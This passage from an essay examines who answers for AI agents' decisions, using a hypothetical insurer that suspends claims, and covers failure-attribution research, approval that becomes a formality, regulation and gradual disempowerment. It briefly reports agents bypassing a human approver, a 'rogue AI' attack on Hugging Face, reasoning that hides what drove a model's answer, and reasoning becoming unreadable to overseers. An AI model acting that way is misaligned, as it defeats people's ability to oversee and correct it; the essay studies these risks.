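In the flooded customer's case, a data vendor's agent might pass on an out-of-date fraud warning at step 2. The insurer's agent might then accept it at step 5 without checking the date, and suspend the claim at step 9. Correcting any one of these errors would have saved her payment, so all three are decisive errors, and under the convention the vendor is to blame.

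*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step differently, as the earliest step after which the task can no longer succeed. After step 2 the insurer's agent could still have checked the date, and after step 5 it could still have left the claim alone. Failure became inevitable only at step 9, so under this definition the insurer's agent is to blame. Both definitions are reasonable, and a company that can choose between them can choose who gets the blame. Neither definition leads to the manager who set the payout target, because she doesn't appear among the steps.

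Even with an agreed definition, software is bad at finding the step where the decisive error occurred. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had language models look for that error. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than guessing. Naming the right agent is easier because a method gets credit even when it points to the wrong one of that agent's steps (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026).

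Newer methods do better. Alva West and colleagues (2025), in *Abduct, Act, Predict*, found the right step in about 47% of failures in systems built by an algorithm, and about 29% in more complicated hand-built ones. Zhu (2026) argues in *StepFinder* that repetitive and noisy logs confuse language models, and uses a small program that scores each step to beat methods that rely on those models. But *DCFA* (2026) reports that existing methods still get worse as the record gets longer, and a company's most serious failures may well have the longest records.

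A method that is right half the time can help an investigator decide where to start reading, but it would be a poor basis for a letter telling the customer what went wrong. The tests are also easier than the insurer's task because the researchers began with runs they knew had failed, whereas the insurer learns that it wrongly suspended an honest claim only if somebody complains or checks.

### Reasons that an agent writes down

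The practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed valued "decision traces" more than ordinary logs. A log records an agent's inputs and outputs, while a trace also includes the reasoning the agent wrote along the way and the tools it used, so it seems to contain the explanation a customer wants.

An agent's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Other Anthropic researchers traced the calculations inside a smaller model as it added 36 and 59. One part estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked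 how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to.

These models are old, and a model that needs many written steps to finish a task can hide less of what it is doing than one that answers a quiz. METR's researchers learned a good deal about the Hugging Face attack from the agents' reasoning, but they could compare that reasoning with what the agents did. An insurer's reviewer who reads that the agent found a builder's estimate "inconsistent with local prices" should check whether the agent looked up local prices.

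The reasoning may also become unreadable. At the same Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways humans could not interpret. He answered "Minus 12 months". According to Liu, he was referring to an OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English, and he said that researchers had no reliable technical solution.

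A fuller explanation must cover how the agent came to behave as it did. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed, and whether the behaviour can be traced to its training. Outside experts would need to run the models and examine training data to do this. An insurer that rents its agent can do neither, so only the developer could explain why the model tends to treat certain customers as suspicious.

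### Letting the agent answer

Cranefield and Oren, who want agents to give accounts themselves, divide accountability into three phases: information, debate and judgement. A log serves only the first phase, but an agent could also take part in the debate. The customer could ask the agent why it doubted her builder and send it a receipt, and the agent could withdraw the suspension or point out that the vendor's record had misled it. An agent designed this way would have to decide in advance what information to keep in case someone asked.

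This could be an improvement for her over a gate attendant who can only recite policy, but the agent's account is hard to check. Cranefield and Oren cite a distinction by Patricia Day and Rudolf Klein between a steward's financial accounts, which an auditor can verify against clear standards, and the persuasive accounts that officials in ancient Athens gave to a public assembly ten times a year. An agent's explanation resembles the Athenian kind, and is only as reliable as the log that someone else can check it against.

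If companies use agents to explain other agents, there may be no person who can explain what an agent did. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts AI development, predicts this for AI companies that automate their own research. He told the senators that humans would be like a board of directors over a company made up entirely of AIs, and would depend on AI-generated explanations to understand what was happening. His prediction assumes much more automation than an insurer has today, but a claims manager who reads only a weekly summary written by her agents already depends on them in a similar way, on a smaller scale.

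### When approval becomes a formality

A company could have a person approve each of an agent's acts beforehand, rather than explain them afterwards. But Painter told the senators that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. The agents involved in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person more than 29 forty-hour weeks to review at one minute each. METR knows of no AI company that strictly requires human oversight of its agents' actions, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, Secure AI Now's summary of a May 2026 METR report.

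Painter's claim is about AI developers, whose agents write code all day. An insurer could assign a person to every suspension, but that person might not do much. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims and the doctors signed off the rejections in batches, so a doctor had formally approved each one. Cigna responded that the process sped up payment for routine tests and that the reviews took place after patients had received their care.

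Approval becomes a formality when the reviewer has too little time to check, sees only the agent's own summary, or faces consequences for refusing, such as a missed target, but none for approving. Even a conscientious reviewer may stop paying attention after the agent has been right 99 times in a row. When the agent makes a mistake, she is in Elish's moral crumple zone because her signature is on it.

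People who work with coding agents often stop approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that new users of its coding tool let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. So they were still supervising, but by stepping in when something looked wrong instead of approving every action. That would work less well at the insurer, because its reviewer never sees the flooded kitchen.

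Approval is more useful for a small number of acts that are hard to reverse. The reviewer needs the original file, time to read it and the authority to refuse, and the software must be unable to proceed without her. Otherwise it may bypass her, as one agent did to an engineering chief who was off work, according to the Singapore working group. The insurer could also test her by slipping 50 suspensions that it knew to be wrong into a month's work. If she approved 45 of them, it would know that her approval was very weak evidence that a suspension was correct.

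### Rules that name a person

Some regulators already require organisations to name in advance the person who will answer for a failure. Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and insurers since 2018, a firm must give the regulator a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulator can punish her personally, but only if it can show that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

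A failure at the bank TSB shows how this works with software. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform run by a supplier in the same banking group, and many customers lost access to their money. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank was managing the supplier properly. He could be fined without having written the faulty software or known about its faults.

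The same reasoning would apply to an insurance executive who accepts a vendor's word that its claims agent is reliable. She might defend herself against a hacking charge by saying she had never read the logs, but that defense would fail here because a reasonable manager would have had somebody read them. It is still unclear what counts as reasonable steps for an AI agent. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects senior managers to have about their firms' AI.

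The regime gives the regulator an executive to question. A customer can find that executive's name on a public register, but the executive has no duty to speak to her.

Audit firms have an older version of the same rule. Under British company law, the partner in charge of an audit signs the report in their own name. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, allows firms to use AI but leaves that partner responsible for the opinion. Its 2025 review of the six largest firms found that they were not formally measuring how automated tools affected audit quality, so a partner can be fully responsible for a tool's work without good evidence about whether the tool does it well.

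Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which IMDA published in January 2026, asks companies to limit in advance what an agent can reach, to divide responsibility among named roles inside the company and with its suppliers, and to decide which acts need human approval. It also warns that people come to trust automated systems too readily, and tells companies to check regularly whether their approvals still work. It treats the problem of empty approval more seriously than any other framework described here, but it is voluntary.

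Once it begins to apply, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require companies that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The authority requirement comes close to Davies's test, since a reviewer who cannot stop the system would not satisfy it. The Act does not require the company to tell the person affected who the overseer is.

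Deployers must also keep the logs that a high-risk system generates, as far as they control them, for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada lasted far longer, so a company that kept logs for only the minimum period could have deleted them long before a tribunal asked for them.

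## Answerability and human influence over institutions

Suppose the insurer keeps its agent's logs for ten years, gives the regulator the name of a responsible executive, and within a month pays every customer whose claim the agent wrongly suspended. The customer with the flooded kitchen gets her money but still no explanation. If insurers, banks, landlords and benefits agencies all worked this way, nobody would end up losing money, but people would have lost most of their say in how these organisations treat them.

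### Institutions that need people to run them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and states even if no AI system rebels and no company intends it. People exert some of this influence deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and have the rest because institutions can't run without them. A government needs people to pay tax, serve in the army and process its paperwork, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and tolerably content even if its leaders don't care about their welfare. That reason weakens as AI takes over the work. People also lose deliberate influence, because they have less to spend when they earn less, while companies that employ hardly anyone can still lobby. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible, because each loss makes the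 next one harder to resist.

They compare this future to a rentier state, a country whose government lives off oil or other resources and needs little from its citizens. Such governments often give their citizens little say. But the comparison is weaker than it looks. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy, and a 2011 study by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over long periods, did not find that oil made them less democratic. Strong institutions that governments' dependence on their citizens helped to produce may survive after that dependence ends.

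*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a fair criticism of a forecast about whole societies, but it matters less for a single insurer, which could replace most of its claims staff with current models.

### Complaints and colleagues

Customers can influence the insurer by leaving or by complaining, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit costs the company money but gives it little information, because a customer who leaves over a wrongful suspension looks the same in the accounts as one who found a cheaper policy. A customer who complains tells the company what went wrong. Hirschman's starting example was the Nigerian railways, which kept serving freight customers badly despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most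 about the service switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain, and public money covered the lost revenue.

Davies's account of accountability sinks depends on the same kind of information. He draws on Stafford Beer, a management theorist who, as DeLong (2024) puts it, wanted to keep the flow of information between "deciders and decided-upon" in balance. New Statesman's *The end of accountability* (2024) quotes Davies's comparison with a cat whose brain a surgeon has partly disconnected. The cat can still walk, eat and perhaps groom itself, but it can't respond to change. Similarly, a claims department could pay every award on time and still be unable to respond to change.

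Feedback may help even if no penalty comes with it. Elston and Wang (2025), in *Low-stakes accountability and public service turnarounds*, argue that feedback and standards can be enough to turn round a failing service, because they direct the limited attention of leaders who run many services. If so, an institution that pays to settle a complaint before anyone has read it loses feedback that might have helped it improve.

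Employees are a second check on a bad rule, a point where the argument of Kulveit and colleagues overlaps with Davies's. A claims handler can phone the builder before she suspends a claim, approve it despite the guidance, refuse to apply the guidance, or tell a journalist. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls such people "institutional advocates", who use their judgement on behalf of the person in front of them. The more of them an organisation employs, the harder a bad rule is to hide. Suppose each handler has a 2% chance of exposing an unfair rule within a year. If an insurer has 50 handlers who act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If it keeps only five to supervise its agents, the chance is about 10%. Real colleagues don't act independently, since they talk to each other and fear the same boss, but having fewer of them would still make exposure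 less likely.

An agent can refuse too, as some of OpenAI's did during the attack on Hugging Face. But the company can then restart it without anyone outside hearing of the refusal, whereas a handler who refuses is still a witness. This is a milder worry than AI henchmen, because it doesn't require anyone to want a crime.

Keeping human staff may not be enough to preserve their check on an institution's decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous agents. If those teams work faster but their output drifts away from what people working alone would have chosen, a company could lose its employees' judgement while still employing them.

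### How a bad rule survives

Suppose the insurer's agent has learned to flag estimates as suspicious if the builder has been in business for less than two years. New builders do send in more false estimates, so the criterion catches some fraud, but it also delays 1,000 honest claims a year.

Before the agent was deployed, a handler who suspended three such claims in a month and then cleared all three would have started phoning the builder before suspending any more. She might have told her supervisor, who could have changed the guidance. Customers who complained would have reached someone who had heard the same complaint the week before.

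Now a second agent handles the complaints. It reads each letter, finds that the insurer owes the money, pays 3,000 dollars and closes the file. The finance department sees compensation of about 250,000 dollars a month, which is within its budget. The fraud manager sees that payouts on suspicious claims have fallen. Neither figure shows the effect on new builders. The criterion can last for years without anyone defending it, because nobody with the power to change it knows it exists. New builders find it harder to get work, and the insurer pays them nothing because they are not its customers.

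The insurer could have learned more from its complaints agent than it did from its handlers. Each handler saw a few letters, while the agent has read all 1,000 and could probably identify within minutes what they have in common. So automation does not have to cut off the information, but somebody has to ask for it, and the insurer has little reason to ask while the suspensions save more than they cost.

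### Courts, voters and customers

Courts, voters and customers can act on an institution whether people or AI agents staff it. Judge McMahon ordered the US government to withdraw 1,400 grant cancellations even though a chatbot had helped to choose them. No law exempts an insurer from liability just for having fewer employees.

That is the best reason to doubt that replacing staff would greatly reduce people's influence. But outsiders act on what they can find out, and much of that has come from insiders. The Robodebt inquiries had written advice from officials who had doubts, and the evidence in McMahon included the acting chairman's email. An agent's log might have recorded the same decisions without any objection.

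Outsiders also need the institution to be able to change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, but find it harder to step in because it has no workable alternative. A judge could order the insurer to have a person check every suspension from next week. If the insurer dismissed its reviewers two years ago, it could comply only by suspending nothing or by paying people who don't know the work. The paper proposes fallback systems, rehearsed plans for switching over, and staff who keep their expertise. An insurer would have to pay for these even in years when it didn't need them.

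Customers can punish a company even if it never explains itself. *Disciplining Banks through Disclosure* (Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2025) found that after the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made complaints about banks public, banks that had received complaints lost uninsured deposits, the money above the limit that the government guarantees. In Hirschman's terms, voice (complaining) had led to exit (leaving). The banks responded by offering higher interest rates, which attract money whether or not a bank has dealt with the complaints. Depositors with that much at stake also watch their banks more closely than most people watch their home insurers, and people who depend on a benefits agency can't leave it at all.

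Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback* raises a different objection to Davies. It argues that the authorities that manage the Colorado River ignored Mexico, weaker states, small farmers and indigenous peoples because of power and politics, and that better communication would have changed little. This seems right for cases where the people in charge already know about the harm. The objection is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument is already about power. If officials ignore people they can ignore without consequences, it matters a great deal whether they still need those people's work.

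### Organisations that never listened

Many organisations were hard to reach long before they had AI agents. *Do national policies for complaint handling in English hospitals support quality improvement?* notes that successive public inquiries have found failings in how National Health Service hospitals handle complaints. Patients were often dissatisfied even though people ran those hospitals.

The closest real counterpart to the insurer is Medicare Advantage, a set of private American health plans that the federal government funds, mostly for people over 65. The plans require doctors to get approval before giving some treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health research organisation KFF, reports that the plans refused 4.1 million requests in 2024 in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed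 against only 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of those. More than eight in ten appeals succeeded in every year from 2019 to 2024, yet insurers kept refusing requests at about the same rate, with 7.4% refused in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024.

KFF cautions that some requests may have been refused only because they lacked the right documents, in which case a successful appeal doesn't show that the original decision was wrong. Insurers have also changed some practices. UnitedHealth, for example, cut the number of services that need approval while regulators were paying closer attention. The figures can't separate the effect of AI from that of other causes, since insurers already use AI to review some requests. They do show that the refusal rate can stay about the same even as appeals keep succeeding.

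Human staff can also carry out a wrong for years. In 2016 US regulators said that Wells Fargo employees, under pressure from sales targets, had opened about two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank had dismissed some 5,300 people over such practices. Like the insurer's agent, these employees pursued a target by means that nobody had ordered in writing. But the practice had already become widely known in 2013, when current and former employees described it to the *Los Angeles Times*. Many of their colleagues must have known and kept quiet, but a few sources were enough to expose it.

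Human staff are an unreliable check on an organisation. Replacing them with AI agents weakens that check less where staff were too frightened or rushed to object, and most where they had time, discretion and some protection, which is more likely in a good claims department than on a sales floor.

### Agents for the customer

Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep pace with the AI systems firms and governments use. People already use chatbots to write complaints, and the results so far depend on who receives the complaints.

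The most encouraging evidence comes from complaints to the CFPB, which also passes them on to companies for a response. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analyses 1,134,512 complaints made between 2015 and 2024. It estimates that using a language model raised the chance of favourable relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). The estimate relies on an instrumental variable, something that affects who uses a chatbot but affects the result in no other way. The people who used chatbots seem to have been those who would otherwise have done worse, so a simple comparison would understate the benefit.

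Courts have been less receptive. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that, excluding prisoners' petitions, people without lawyers brought 11.33% of federal civil suits before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards. By the last quarter of the 2025 financial year, the share was 22.3%. Cohen-Sasson also flagged complaints that seemed AI-assisted, based on signs such as even sentence lengths and vocabulary typical of AI. Among complaints written without a court form, the flagged ones cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended, against 53.6% of the others. There was no sign that flagged cases won more often.

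The method can't show that AI caused the rise in suits or the dismissals. People with weak cases may be more likely to ask a chatbot than to find a lawyer willing to take their case. If the win rate holds while the number of suits grows, more people win in total. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems, found that favourable stories outnumbered bad ones by about 20 to 1, but users reported success less often when their opponents had more legal representation. People who win are also more likely to post about it.

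Complaints bodies report receiving many more complaints. *Generative complaints* collects figures from a dozen British bodies and finds a broad rise over three years, though it calls the evidence that AI contributed circumstantial. Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* reports that the Australian Financial Complaints Authority received over 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier. Complaints to the European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates EU institutions, rose from 2,264 in 2024 to 3,490 in 2025. Her office believes this is partly because AI tools suggest her to people looking for help. She opened 415 inquiries in 2024 and 492 in 2025, so the rate fell from about 18 to 14 per 100 complaints.

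Harris (2026), chief operating officer of Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, writes in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* that AI helps some vulnerable people to express complicated experiences. But in a small sample, up to a third of responses to the service's first assessments seemed to rely heavily on AI, and some claims firms have answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages. Caseworkers have to spend time checking every invented precedent, which lengthens the queue for everybody.

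Making complaints easier could still change what the insurer does. Under the hypothetical figures for its incentives, wrongful suspensions stop being profitable once about 22% of customers like the one with the flooded kitchen sue. If only 10% sue now, a tool that doubled that share would nearly reach the threshold, and one that tripled it would exceed it.

Customers would then be paid more reliably, but they might not get explanations more reliably. Harris reports that many financial firms have begun using AI to sort cases, and the law firm Trowers & Hamlins says that some public bodies also use it to help draft replies. A customer's agent could write to the insurer's complaints agent and settle for 3,000 dollars within a minute. All 1,000 customers might be paid this way without any human on either side learning about the new builders. The customers' agents would restore some human influence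 if they compared their cases, found the pattern and took it to a regulator or a newspaper. A settlement that forbids disclosure would prevent this, and an agent whose supplier also sells software to insurers might not do it.

### Signs of erosion

The most direct measure of lost influence is the share of decisions for which people can still reach a human. A regulator could draw 500 decisions at random and have somebody try to contact the organisation about each one. It should count a case only if the caller reached a person who could see the reasons and change the decision. Otherwise an organisation could improve its score by hiring staff with no authority to change decisions.

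Appeals are harder to interpret. A falling success rate could mean that first decisions have improved or that appeals have become a formality. Let *w* be the share of refusals that were wrong, *a* the share that people appeal against and *s* the share of appeals that succeed. If every successful appeal corrects a wrong refusal, the share of wrong refusals that appeals put right is

*a* × *s* / *w*

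In Medicare Advantage in 2024, people appealed 11.5% of refusals and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded, so appeals overturned about 9% of all refusals. If, for illustration, 30% of refusals were wrong, appeals corrected fewer than a third of the wrong ones. Working out the true share requires checking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

Since 2026, American rules have required many health insurers to publish some figures on refusals and appeals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% on the federal insurance marketplace. Medicare Advantage is the only one of the three in which an outside reviewer automatically sees every refusal that the insurer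 upholds, and a government inspector has suggested that this makes insurers look harder at the first appeal. But insurers do not have to publish how many appeals they received, which services they refused or why, and the required figures do not show whether a person made the decision.

Neither measure shows whether a complaint changed a rule. The European Ombudsman's annual report comes closest. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* reports that EU institutions followed her proposed solutions in 89% of cases and accepted 78% of the improvements she suggested at the end of inquiries. These rates cover only the minority of complaints that lead to an inquiry, and an institution can accept a suggestion without acting on it. An insurer could measure whether complaints change its rules by counting how many of this year's upheld complaints have a cause it conceded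 last year. If 900 out of 1,000 do, the insurer is compensating people for its mistakes without correcting the causes.

That count depends on how the insurer labels its complaints, and an insurer that labels them all "delay" will find no pattern. A BMJ blog post on health care proposes a remedy that requires very little technology, which is to give board members from outside management a standing right to read a small random sample of raw feedback before executives summarise it. If half of the insurer's letters mentioned a new builder, a director who read 20 of them at random would expect to find about ten that did.
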